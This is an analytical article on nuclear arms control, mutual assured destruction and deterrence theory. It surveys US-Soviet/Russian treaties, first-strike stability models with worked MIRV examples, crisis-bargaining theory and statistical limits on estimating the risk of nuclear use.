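# Nuclear arms control, mutual assured destruction and the risk of nuclear use

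## The two claims and the treaties they are about

In nuclear arms control, states agree to limit, inspect or ban nuclear weapons or their testing. Most of its history consists of treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is a condition in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither gains by striking. Strategists have used both arms control and MAD to explain why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, although nine states now possess them.

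Nuclear weapons have not been used in war for eighty-one years. One explanation is that leaders held back because they expected retaliation, as MAD predicts. Another is that treaties helped by shaping the arsenals and opening them to inspection. Both are causal claims that depend on what would have happened otherwise, and the record is consistent with either. It is also consistent with the danger always having been small, or with it having been large and humanity having been lucky. The question therefore has two parts, what has prevented nuclear use and what would now make it more or less likely. The answers may differ, because a restraint that held in 1962 may not hold with different leaders and weapons.

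### Weapons and stability

A warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes. A delivery vehicle is the missile or bomber that carries one or more warheads to the target. Strategic delivery vehicles, which the United States and Russia can use to reach each other's territory, are land-based intercontinental missiles, missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. One missile may carry several warheads that can each hit a different target, an arrangement called MIRV. A state can also load fewer warheads than a missile can hold and store the rest. Adding them later is called "upload". Warheads and delivery vehicles therefore need separate limits and separate checks. A satellite can photograph a silo, but it cannot detect how many warheads are on the missile inside.

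A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its forces would survive a nuclear attack in working order for it to strike back. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers contribute most because they are hard to find, whereas silos, bomber bases and ports have known positions. Counterforce, which means targeting the other side's nuclear weapons rather than its cities, threatens that capability.

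First-strike stability holds when neither side would do better by striking first, even in a crisis. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis explained that it fails when going first brings a large advantage and leaders come to think that war is likely. They then compare attacking with being attacked, instead of with peace. A government that wants no war can then start one, and its precautions give the other side the same reason to strike first. Jervis added that the usual analysis leaves out how much each government values continued peace. A satisfied state may wait even when going first would give it an advantage, while one that expects its position to decline may attack for a slight advantage.

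Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong reason to build more weapons. It can fail while first-strike stability holds. In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile medium-range missile aimed at Western Europe. Its mobility made it hard to destroy, which counted in its favour by the usual criteria, and Soviet officials could point to American arguments for mobile missiles. The SS-20 still alarmed NATO and, according to the historian Francis Gavin in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), led to the last great superpower crisis of the Cold War.

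The two governments formally agreed on a definition of strategic stability only once, in June 1990. According to the Russian scholar Alexey Arbatov (2019), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, they defined it as a relationship without incentives for a first nuclear strike, to be achieved by preventing missile defences from blocking retaliation, putting fewer warheads on each delivery vehicle, and favouring forces that can survive an attack.

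### Three routes to nuclear use

Nuclear use could come about through deliberate attack, through the escalation of a smaller war, or through accident or misreading.

In a deliberate attack, a leader launches expecting to come out ahead, or at least to do better than by waiting. MAD bears most directly on this route, since a leader who expects annihilation in return has little reason to strike. Treaties that limit missile defences and multiple warheads also help by protecting each side's ability to retaliate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, holds down the number of governments able to launch such an attack.

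Escalation is the growth of a war that begins with conventional weapons or a few nuclear ones. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Thomas Schelling, an economist whose work shaped deterrence theory, advised President Kennedy to plan any nuclear use mainly as a bargaining signal and only secondarily to destroy targets. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later objected that if one side used three weapons, the other might reply with six and the first with twelve, until one side sought the advantage of a full first strike.

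MAD has an ambiguous effect on escalation. Strategists describe a stability-instability paradox, in which a stable nuclear balance may make smaller wars more likely because nobody believes a state would risk its own destruction over a limited attack. Jervis answered that leaders cannot be sure a small war will stay small, and that this uncertainty restrains them. But this restraint depends on a real danger of losing control, so a state that removed the danger would also remove the restraint. Treaties have done little to address escalation. A 1987 treaty eliminated medium-range ground-launched missiles, but no treaty has capped American and Russian battlefield nuclear weapons.

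The third route, accident or misreading, covers launches that nobody would have ordered with correct information, such as an unauthorised firing or a response to a false alarm or to an exercise that looks like an attack. The threat of retaliation cannot deter a leader who believes that enemy missiles are already in the air. Preparing to retaliate may even add to the danger. Arbatov points out that Russia's silo missiles are vulnerable, so Russian plans provide for launching them on warning, before the attacking warheads land, and a fault in the warning system could then start the war. Both countries have had false alarms. Risk-reduction measures, such as a hotline between capitals or advance notice of missile launches, lower the chance of accident or misreading without limiting weapons.

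In practice the routes overlap, and Schelling treated surprise attack, accidental war and miscalculation as one problem in a 1961 report. Scholars disagree about how much of the danger comes from accidents. Gavin finds little historical evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or inadvertent escalation, driven mainly by military considerations, have caused modern wars. Jervis found it hard to name a war that both sides would have called off just after it began if they could have returned to the prewar terms. But most of the wars they have in mind predate missiles that can cross an ocean in half an hour, which limits how far the record applies.

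### What arms control is for

The theory behind the treaties took shape among scholars in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1960. Schelling and his colleague Morton Halperin summarized it a year later in *Strategy and Arms Control*. According to the book, which Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), arms control aims to avoid a war that neither side wants, reduce the costs and risks of preparing for one, and limit its scope and violence if it comes.

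Their premise was that enemies who can destroy each other share an interest in avoiding that outcome, and can cooperate on military matters while remaining enemies. This separated arms control from disarmament, whose goal is fewer weapons. Jeffrey Larsen notes in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (edited by Larsen and Wirtz, 2009) that an agreement could even permit more weapons of some kind if the increase made a crisis less dangerous. Arms control also did not have to take the form of a treaty. In 1991 and 1992, Washington and Moscow announced parallel cuts in their short-range nuclear weapons without signing anything.

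The aims can conflict. Schelling and Halperin accepted that an agreement that kept local wars from spreading might also make them more frequent, and thought this could be an acceptable tradeoff. Gavin writes that after the first limits of 1972, both superpowers kept to the permitted numbers but moved into a more expensive competition in quality, with American efforts including stealth, accuracy and new missiles. Countries can thus comply with a treaty's terms, and perhaps lower the chance of war, without saving any money.

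### Four positions

Some writers hold that deterrence prevents war and that treaties follow from it. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, came close to this view in 1976, when he argued that a Soviet-American war was so unlikely that arms control should concentrate on saving money. John Maurer, whom Gavin quotes, suggested that if nuclear weapons rule out war by themselves, the exact make-up of the arsenals may matter little. On this view, states sign treaties that commit them to what they would have done anyway. Researchers call this a selection effect, and where it occurs, compliance does not prove that a treaty worked.

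Schelling and Halperin held that treaties make deterrence safe. Retaliation prevents war only while the forces on both sides can survive an attack, and rivals who act alone may build forces that put that survival in doubt. Nancy Gallagher, in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, calls this the "Cambridge community" logic and stresses that its originators worried more about the technical character of the forces than about their size.

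Arbatov goes further and argues that deterrence can support peace only together with negotiated limits. Without them, he argues, it feeds an endless arms race and brings the great powers to the brink of war in any serious crisis. He wants the limits agreed and written down, whereas Schelling and Halperin thought that tacit restraint could achieve some of what a treaty does.

A fourth group doubts that either claim explains enough. Even Arbatov, who has faith in treaties, credits "sheer luck" for the outcome of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. Others point to norms. Schelling wrote in 1966 that a nuclear attack on China would rupture "antinuclear traditions." But Gallagher thinks arms control agreements strengthened the norm of non-use, so the effects of norms are hard to separate from those of treaties.

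Gavin and Jervis credit the peace to politics. Gavin argues that the superpowers calmed their worst dispute in 1963 through a tacit bargain in which the United States kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union stopped pressing its demands on West Berlin. At the time, the United States had an overwhelming lead in strategic weapons, and no treaty capped either arsenal. This is evidence against the view that a stable balance or arms limits kept the peace. It is weaker evidence against treaties in general, because the first test ban also dates from 1963.

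The dispute is blunter in American politics. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) describes two camps. One thinks agreements do little to restrain adversaries and restrain American forces too much. The other values agreements because they increase openness, make military planning easier and protect against surprise.

### The agreements

Each position has to account for the same agreements and the means of checking them. National technical means are the satellites and sensors a state uses to check a treaty without entering the other side's territory. On-site inspection is a visit by one party's inspectors to the other's bases or factories. Early American proposals required intrusive inspection before any limits. The Cambridge scholars accepted a less demanding standard, which Gallagher summarizes as checks that could deter serious violations or reveal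 them in time to prevent harm. That standard made the agreements of 1972 possible.

The table lists the main agreements that both Washington and Moscow signed.

| Signed | Agreement | What it limited or banned | How the parties checked it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline agreement | No weapons; set up a direct link between the capitals | No checks needed | Still in operation |
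| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Tests in the air, in space and under water | National technical means | In force |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | The spread of nuclear weapons to further states | Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency | In force |
| 1972 | SALT I Interim Agreement | Number of land-based and submarine missile launchers | National technical means | Term ended in 1977; both sides went on observing it |
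| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Missile defences: 200, later 100, interceptors each | National technical means | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | National technical means; on-site measurement from 1990 | In force since 1990 |
| 1979 | SALT II | Delivery vehicles, with lower caps for those with MIRVs | National technical means | Never entered into force; United States dropped its limits in 1986 |
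| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspection until 2001, national technical means | United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of a violation |
| 1988 | Launch notification agreement | No weapons; requires advance notice of long-range missile launches | The notices themselves | In force |
| 1991 | START I | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 delivery vehicles each | On-site inspection, data exchange, missile-test data | Expired in December 2009 |
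| 1993 | START II | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads each; no MIRVs on land-based missiles | START I methods, with added inspections | Never entered into force; Russia renounced it in 2002 |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All nuclear explosions | Worldwide network of sensors | Has not entered into force |
| 2002 | Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads each | No checks of its own; START I inspections until 2009 | New START replaced it in 2011 |
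| 2010 | New START | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers each | Up to 18 on-site inspections a year, data exchange, national technical means | Expired in February 2026 |

SALT II and New START show that a treaty's legal status can differ from its practical effect. President Carter asked the Senate to set SALT II aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. According to a fact sheet by the Arms Control Association, both governments still pledged to keep to its terms, but President Reagan abandoned them in May 1986. New START stayed legally in force after its checks had stopped. Inspections ceased during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In early 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data, and the United States then withheld its own.

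The agreements still in force restrict testing or the spread of nuclear weapons, or help the American and Russian governments communicate, but none caps either country's arsenal. New START expired on 5 February 2026 and has no successor. The Chinese, Russian and American presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks on 19 November, but without any steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

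## What theory predicts when weapons are limited

Since New START lapsed, no treaty has capped the two largest arsenals. Whether that matters depends on what leaders weigh in a crisis. If knowing that the other side could retaliate with some warheads is enough to deter them, a cap changes little. If they compare the losses from striking first with the losses from waiting, the number and type of weapons on each side could determine their choice. There is no direct historical test because, as Kugler and Zagare (1990) point out in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, the superpowers never fought each other. Models cannot replace the missing evidence, but they can show which assumptions lead to which conclusion.

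### Why a small force may be enough

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known argument that a few survivable weapons are enough to deter an attack. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he distinguished defence, which makes an attack hard to carry out, from deterrence, which threatens to make the attacker suffer for it. A state with nuclear weapons can punish an enemy severely without defeating it first, so it can deter an attack even with almost no defences.

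Leaders have often gambled on winning a conventional war, as Japan's did in 1941, because defeat seemed distant and the likely losses limited. In a nuclear war they would be gambling with their country's survival. Waltz therefore thought it was a mistake to focus, as people usually do, on whether the victim would really retaliate, because a leader who believes only that the victim *may* retaliate already has enough reason not to attack. Once deterrence has failed, a government may gain nothing by destroying the enemy's cities and may invite further attacks on its own, but the attacker cannot count on that restraint.

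A deterrent force can therefore be small. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, variously defined the damage needed for deterrence as a fifth to a fourth of the Soviet population and half to two-thirds of Soviet industry. Waltz called such estimates "absurdly high". The ten largest Soviet cities held a quarter of the country's industrial capacity, and he cited a 1974 estimate that China, with a far smaller and cruder force, could probably strike on that scale. He doubted that any political aim was worth losing Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, and perhaps then Moscow. By the same reasoning, an American lead of ten thousand warheads to six thousand did not affect American security, and an arms race between secure deterrent forces was pointless. Limits on numbers would then save money but have little other effect.

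Waltz set three conditions for deterrence. Part of the force must appear able to survive an attack and strike back, its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and nobody must be able to fire the weapons by accident or without authority. He thought new nuclear states could meet all three, because warheads are small and easy to hide. A state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its rivals infer that it had more. An attacker would have to know how many warheads there were, where they were, and that nobody would move or fire them before the attack arrived. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee destroying all of them.

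This argument is about what leaders should conclude from their situation, and historians need archival evidence to establish whether American and Soviet leaders reached that conclusion.

### How force structure can reward a first strike

Waltz also stated the premise of the opposing case: "Mutual vulnerability of forces leads to mutual fear of surprise attack". If each side could destroy the other's weapons in one strike, each would fear that the other was about to try. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, warned in 1959 that deterrence "is not automatic". In his essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he objected to treating the arms race as a matter of matching striking forces. Equal forces may both be vulnerable, in which case equality protects neither side.

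A simple example shows how much the type of weapon matters. Two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and one attacks by aiming two warheads at each of the other's silos. Each warhead has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the attacker destroys 91 percent of the silos it aims at.

If every missile carries one warhead and the attacker aims two warheads at each silo, its 1,000 missiles cover 500 silos and destroy about 455. If every missile carries ten, 200 missiles cover all 1,000 silos and destroy about 910. In a further case, each side also has 400 warheads on submarines that the other cannot find, and the attacker holds its own submarines in reserve.

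| After the first strike | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles the attacker used | 1,000 | 200 |
| Silo missiles the victim lost | 455 | 910 |
| Victim's remaining warheads, in silos | 545 | 900 |
| Victim's remaining warheads, with submarines | 945 | 1,300 |
| Attacker's remaining warheads, with submarines | 400 | 8,400 |

MAD holds in both cases. Waltz estimated that hundreds of warheads could destroy either superpower as a viable society, and the victim has at least 945 left. It has more left when the missiles carry ten warheads each, because every surviving silo holds ten. That force therefore looks slightly better if judged only by the ability to retaliate.

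Missiles with ten warheads look much worse than single-warhead missiles to a government that expects an attack. With single warheads, an attacker uses 1,000 missiles to destroy 455 and ends up weaker than its victim. Sending one warhead to every silo would destroy about 700, but the attacker would still use more missiles than it destroyed. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker uses a fifth of its silo force to destroy nine-tenths of the other side's. The side that waits loses 9,100 warheads and then faces an enemy that still has 8,400.

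If each missile carries *m* warheads and the attacker assigns two to each silo, each missile destroys 0.455 × *m* enemy missiles on average, which exceeds one once *m* reaches three. The 1972 interim agreement counted launchers, so both forces in the example would have complied with the same ceiling, although striking first is a disadvantage with one and an advantage with the other. Later negotiators therefore tried to limit warheads, and MIRVs on silo missiles in particular. START II would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. Submarine missiles with several warheads are less of a concern because an attacker cannot destroy many warheads with one shot if it cannot find the submarine.

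This calculation rests on two assumptions that favor the attacker. First, it assumes that the two warheads hit or miss independently. If a shared fault, such as a guidance error, makes both miss, the second adds nothing, and 300 silos survive with 3,000 warheads inside. Second, it assumes that the victim leaves its missiles in the ground. In *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, Brito and Intriligator (1974) added missile flight time to their model of a missile war. A country that detects the launch can fire before its silos are hit, so the attacker may be using warheads on empty silos.

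That escape risks a launch on a false alarm, and a government with 9,100 warheads at stake has a strong reason to accept the risk. A heavily MIRVed silo force therefore fits poorly with Waltz's condition that a force's survival must not depend on firing early. He would reply that the rest of the force makes early firing unnecessary. When Americans feared for their silos, he noted that even without them the submarine and bomber fleets would each carry thousands of weapons.

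Both arguments therefore rest on survivable forces, but they differ on how easily states can get and keep them. Waltz argues that a sensible government will build such a force on its own and at little cost. Advocates of limits think that if two governments also try to limit the damage they would suffer in a war, each may make the other's force vulnerable.

Forces became less tempting to attack after 1990, when the two governments agreed on a definition of stability. Arbatov reported in 2019 that the number of warheads per delivery vehicle had fallen from about five to about two, and that the share of more survivable weapons had risen from 30–40 percent to 60–70 percent. In the models he cites, an attacker under realistic conditions could destroy no more than half of the other side's forces, and would use 20 percent more weapons than it hit. Those figures describe arsenals under New START's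 limits, which no longer apply.

### Why missile defences belong in the same bargain

Missile defenses can threaten the other side, depending on how many warheads it has left to fire. Suppose that the attacker in the example also has 300 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. They would stop about 3 percent of an untouched force of 10,400 warheads. But an attacker with ten warheads per missile can send four to each silo. This takes 400 missiles and leaves only about eight silos, with roughly 80 warheads. Including those on its submarines, the victim has about 480 warheads left. The same 300 interceptors would now stop more than 60 percent of the retaliation, and 500 would stop all of it, ending MAD.

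With single-warhead missiles, the attacker can destroy at most 700 silos, which leaves the victim 700 warheads, including those at sea. Even if the attacker had 500 perfect interceptors, 200 warheads would still get through. MIRVs and missile defences are therefore far more dangerous in combination than separately.

No one has perfect interceptors, but planners have to prepare for what a rival may have in ten years. According to Miller and Arbatov's *Nuclear Perils in a New Era* (2021), fear of a breakthrough in defence helped drive the arms race before 1970. Each side responded to possible defences by building a larger offensive force, which could exhaust any number of interceptors and cost considerably less. Glenn Kent, then an Air Force brigadier general, spent most of a year in the 1960s comparing ways to limit damage to the United States. His memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*,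 recounts a similar finding, that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment at less expense with a larger attack.

MIRVs are a cheap way to add warheads without adding missiles, so a government that expects to face missile defences has a reason to build them. Those MIRVs then threaten the other side's silos. Limiting defences, as the 1972 treaty did by capping interceptors, removes this reason for building MIRVs. The wish to destroy the enemy's missiles before launch remains a motive, however, and the treaty did not limit MIRVs themselves.

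After the Reagan administration revived the idea of a nationwide missile shield, RAND analysts Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that nationwide defences built by either superpower in competition with the other's offences would generally erode first-strike stability. This result assumes an opponent with a large arsenal. Against a country with a handful of missiles, the same defence might stop an attack even if the defender had not struck first, so the argument changes, as it does in Robert Powell's work on crises, discussed below.

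### Can disarmament raise the chance of war?

If vulnerability makes striking first attractive, having fewer weapons does not necessarily reduce the danger. Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, found that either an arms race or a disarming race could lead to peace or to war, depending on where the two countries start and stop.

Their work grew out of a pair of equations for a missile war, which Brito and Intriligator set out in 1974. A country's stock of missiles shrinks as it fires them and as enemy missiles destroy them:

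dM₁/dt = −a₁M₁ − a₂b₂f₂M₂

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two sides' missile stocks, a₁ and a₂ are their rates of fire, b₂ is the share of the enemy's missiles aimed at missiles, and f₂ is the number of missiles each such shot destroys. The remaining shots hit cities and cause v₂ casualties each, so casualties grow at the rate a₂(1 − b₂)v₂M₂. In the basic model, the best strategy is to fire at missiles first and then switch entirely to cities.

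Kugler and Zagare explain that the later model adds two thresholds of expected damage for each country. A country will not start a war if it expects damage above the higher threshold, and will consider starting one if it expects damage below the lower. Between the two, it is not inclined to attack, but nothing firmly stops it. When both countries expect damage above the higher threshold, they are in the "cone" of mutual deterrence. When both expect damage below the lower one, they are in a region of forced initiation, where each could attack and knows that the other could.

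For example, suppose two countries have equal numbers of single-warhead missiles in silos and no submarines, and one fires a missile at each of the other's silos. If each missile has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target, 30 percent of the victim's missiles survive on average. Suppose also that no leader would start a war that brought 150 warheads in return, but that a leader in a bitter dispute might accept 30.

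- With 1,000 missiles each, 300 survive and deterrence holds.
- With 500 each, exactly 150 survive, which is the edge of the cone.
- With 400 each, 120 survive, and both countries are in the grey area.
- With 90 each, 27 survive, and either side might strike for fear that the other will.

Halving the two forces from 1,000 does not make war more likely, but cutting them to 90 does. Building up from 90 to 600 makes war less likely. If better guidance raises the chance of success to 0.9, only 100 weapons in a force of 1,000 would survive an attack, and each side would need 1,500 to return to the cone. By this reasoning, Intriligator and Brito concluded that the Soviet-American build-up of the 1960s and 1970s had lowered the chance of war and also protected against improvements in the weapons.

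The conclusion depends on the forces being vulnerable. If each country has 400 warheads on submarines that nobody can find, at least 400 survive an attack no matter how many silo missiles it has. The dangerous region disappears, and both countries could safely scrap their silos. In the model, cuts are dangerous when they remove survivable weapons or leave so few weapons that the rest are easy to destroy. Advocates of limits can accept that, since Schelling and Halperin never equated arms control with smaller numbers.

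Kugler and Zagare had a deeper objection, which was that the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war for years before they reached the cone around 1974. Deterrence was unstable in those years, according to the model. American satisfaction with the status quo might explain why the United States did not attack. But it does not explain why the Soviet Union did not strike China, a bitter rival, while China's arsenal was small, which the model can attribute only to luck.

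Their alternative drops the assumption that the absolute cost of war determines whether states fight, and assumes instead that leaders look for marginal gains whether the stakes are small or enormous. On that assumption, either war or peace is possible when a satisfied power and a dissatisfied challenger are nearly equal. About half of past transitions between major powers ended in a major war. Zagare later argued that theorists had brought in the cost of war to explain away a mismatch between theory and fact. Like the model it replaces, the alternative rests on wars fought before nuclear weapons, and nobody knows whether the pattern still holds now that these weapons exist.

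### Measuring the temptation

RAND analysts tried to turn the argument over vulnerability into a test for actual arsenals. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared how a country would fare if it struck first with how it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy strike. Kent and Thaler developed the method a year later in a full RAND report, *First-Strike Stability*.

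Let C₁ be the damage a country suffers if it strikes first and C₂ the damage it suffers if the enemy does. A leader who puts the probability of an enemy strike at *q* expects to lose *q* × C₂ by waiting, assuming no loss if the enemy doesn't attack. Striking first looks better when *q* is greater than C₁/C₂, so a lower ratio means that a smaller perceived risk of attack is enough to make a first strike look better.

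In the example with ten warheads per missile, the side that strikes first faces 1,300 surviving warheads, while a side that waits and is attacked faces up to 8,400. If damage were proportional to the number of warheads, the ratio of damage from striking first to damage from being struck first would be 0.15, and a leader who thought an attack even 20 percent likely would do better to strike first. With single-warhead missiles, the side that strikes first faces 945 warheads and the side that waits faces only 400, so striking first would be worse even if a leader were certain of an attack.

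But damage does not rise in proportion to the number of warheads, because there are only so many cities. If 1,300 warheads would destroy 95 percent of what a government values and 8,400 would destroy 99 percent, the ratio of the two percentages is 0.96, and a leader would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking first. Waltz similarly argued that beyond some number, additional warheads hardly matter. Much of the dispute over limits is therefore about how steeply damage rises with the number of warheads that arrive, and whether leaders in a crisis would compare numbers of warheads or numbers of cities destroyed.

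The RAND results partly support both sides. Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the forces of 1988, even with about five warheads per delivery vehicle. That fits the view that a large reserve of survivable weapons outweighs the effect of MIRVs. They also found that cuts alone would do little for stability and could reduce it, because the types of weapons and how they were based mattered more than the totals. They recommended pairing reductions with bases that were harder to destroy, which a treaty might do by moving warheads from silos to submarines.

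### Crises as contests in risk

A first-strike advantage matters only if leaders come to believe that war is close, and the ratio leaves out how a crisis might lead them to believe this. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, used game models to identify four general conditions that guarantee no one will strike first, even when one side has an advantage in doing so. Powell concluded that the usual logic of crisis stability overemphasizes this advantage, which is one of several interacting factors.

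*Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) explains how a crisis unfolds when both sides can destroy each other. Neither can credibly threaten to do so on purpose, but Schelling proposed that a state can instead make "threats that leave something to chance". It can mobilise, blockade or begin a limited war, which raises the danger for both sides that events will get out of control. Each prefers the other to back down, and the crisis continues until one finds the risk intolerable or the disaster happens.

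Powell defines a state's resolve as the maximum risk of a nuclear strike that it would run to prevail. For example, a state might lose nothing by winning a dispute, 10 by backing down, and 1,000 in a nuclear strike. Holding on is worthwhile as long as the risk times 1,000 is less than 10, so the state's resolve is 1 percent. If backing down would mean a loss of 50, because the dispute concerns an ally or the state's own territory, its resolve rises to 5 percent.

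If both governments know which of them has more resolve, the less resolved one gives way at the start, because holding out would only mean giving way later at greater risk, so there is no crisis. Crises occur when the balance of resolve is uncertain and each side thinks the other will probably yield. The number of warheads matters only because it affects how destructive a war would be, and past a certain point changing the number makes little difference. A cap on warheads would therefore do little to prevent such a crisis, while anything that made each side's interests clearer might do more.

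Missile defence can lead a state to press harder in a crisis. If a defence would stop half of all attacks, the expected loss from an attack falls from 1,000 to 500, and a state with 10 at stake will run a 2 percent risk of attack instead of 1 percent. Powell studied a crisis between the United States and a small nuclear state, and found that American defences would make the smaller state somewhat more likely to back down. Unless the defences were extremely effective, they would also raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States and the risk that weapons would get through. In the model, the United States knows how effective its defences are and reasonably chooses to run more risk.

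All these models assume a government that controls its weapons and compares outcomes. Waltz thought deterrence needed only rulers who dislike catastrophic risks, and that strategists had imagined desperate rulers without explaining how they would become desperate. He also expected opponents to take care not to corner a nuclear state. He may be right about rulers, but his argument does not cover a launch that no ruler chose. Powell's contest depends on such a launch being possible, yet under Waltz's third condition, states should remove as much of that danger as they can.

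### The stability-instability paradox

The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that once both sides are sure that neither will use nuclear weapons first, the one with stronger conventional forces may find war attractive.

Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, gave a formal basis to the idea that nuclear instability can make conventional war less likely. In the model, a state's incentive to strike first depends on the other side's second-strike capability and on what each side expects the other to do. When either side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, the probability of conventional war drops sharply, because a state that starts a small war might provoke a nuclear one.

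This is a serious objection to treaties that make first strikes unattractive, but it does not follow that they raise the chance of nuclear use. Suppose that a conventional war between two nuclear states has a one in twenty chance of turning nuclear, and that survivable forces and better communication reduce this to one in a hundred. Conventional wars would have to become more than five times as frequent for the danger of nuclear use to rise. They could easily become twice as frequent, which would do great harm even though nuclear use would be less likely.

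The paradox also depends on leaders believing that a conventional war will stay conventional, and Waltz, like Jervis, doubted that they would believe this. Waltz thought that nuclear states could fight without fear of escalation only where little was at stake, as the United States did in Vietnam. He thought the border between East and West Europe had been free even of skirmishes because much was at stake there. Kugler and Zagare infer from the model of thresholds that if both sides built effective missile defences, neither could threaten unacceptable destruction, and a massive conventional war would become more likely.

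Different accounts may fit different confrontations. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that nuclear crises follow different logics, and that this helps explain why statistical studies have variously found that nuclear weapons have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on crisis outcomes. Tests of the paradox also include this mixture of cases.

### What a third large arsenal changes

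Nearly all of this reasoning involves two players. Waltz thought the number mattered because, with two great powers, each knows who threatens it, alliances count for little, and relative strength is easier to judge. He did not worry about additional nuclear states because he expected no third country to match the superpowers. China's build-up has weakened that premise. *Double Deterrence* (Zagare, 2023) accordingly analyses a case with two challengers and one defender.

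Suppose the example also includes a third country with 1,000 single-warhead silo missiles. With only two countries, a force like this was poorly suited to a first strike. But two countries acting together have 2,000 missiles, enough to send two warheads to each of the third country's silos and destroy 910 of them. The third country keeps 90 silo missiles and its 400 submarine warheads. The ban on MIRVs therefore protects silos much less against two opponents acting together than against one.

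Governments may respond by trying to match both rivals at once, but three countries cannot all do so. If A needs as many weapons as B and C together, B as many as A and C, and C as many as A and B, then the total must equal twice itself, which is possible only if all three have none. If all three insist on this kind of parity, no treaty that lets them keep weapons can satisfy them, and an arms race among them has no natural end.

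A government that cares only about retaliation is better off. It needs enough survivable warheads to punish one attacker and still deter the other, which might double the number it needs, but it can stop building once it has them. Two partners in a first strike would also have to trust each other deeply, because whichever fired its silo missiles first would be left weaker than its partner. Waltz argued that separate nuclear forces do not add up, because no state will let another make a decision for it that might be suicidal. He also argued that the Soviet Union's need to worry about British, French and Chinese retaliation strengthened deterrence even as it complicated Soviet calculations. According to Kugler and Zagare, Intriligator and Brito went further, holding that the probability of nuclear war is high when a few states have small stockpiles and falls towards zero as more states acquire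 large ones.

That conclusion leaves out mistakes, which become more likely as more countries have nuclear weapons. Each added country brings another warning system and chain of command, and a third country turns one pair of rivals into three. If a missile's origin is unclear, the country it hits may retaliate against the wrong one.

Missile defences also become harder to bargain over. In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered a national defence that its supporters justified by the threat from small nuclear states. But interceptors built against a third country can also stop the second country's missiles. In the earlier example, 300 interceptors meant for C would stop more than 60 percent of what B could fire after a first strike by A. B would therefore have reason to add warheads, whatever A intended. A limit on defences that satisfied A and B would leave A exposed to C.

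## Statistical studies of nuclear weapons, treaties and war

The models' conclusions differ largely because their assumptions about leaders differ, and the historical record might show which assumptions are more accurate. Researchers have counted wars, smaller clashes and weapons programmes. They have compared nuclear-armed states with other states, and treaty members with non-members. They have had no nuclear wars to count since 1945.

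### What 81 years without nuclear use can show

A long run without an event limits how frequent the event is likely to be. If every year carries the same chance of nuclear use, *p*, whatever happened the year before, the chance of 81 years without it is (1 − *p*)^81. By convention, statisticians reject any *p* that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The rule of three approximates the highest *p* they would not reject as 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials without an event. Here that is 3/81, or about 3.7 percent a year.

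| Yearly risk of nuclear use | Chance of 81 years without it |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (once in 10,000 years) | 99% |
| 0.5% (once in 200 years) | 67% |
| 1% (once in 100 years) | 44% |
| 2% (once in 50 years) | 19% |
| 3.7% (once in 27 years) | 5% |
| 5% (once in 20 years) | 1.6% |

The record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 percent and weak evidence about anything below 2 percent. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, a paper for the US Air War College, concluded that the available data are not enough to distinguish a nuclear war expected every 10,000 years from one expected every 100. The table supports this conclusion. The record is only a little more than twice as likely under the lower rate, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 69 percent.

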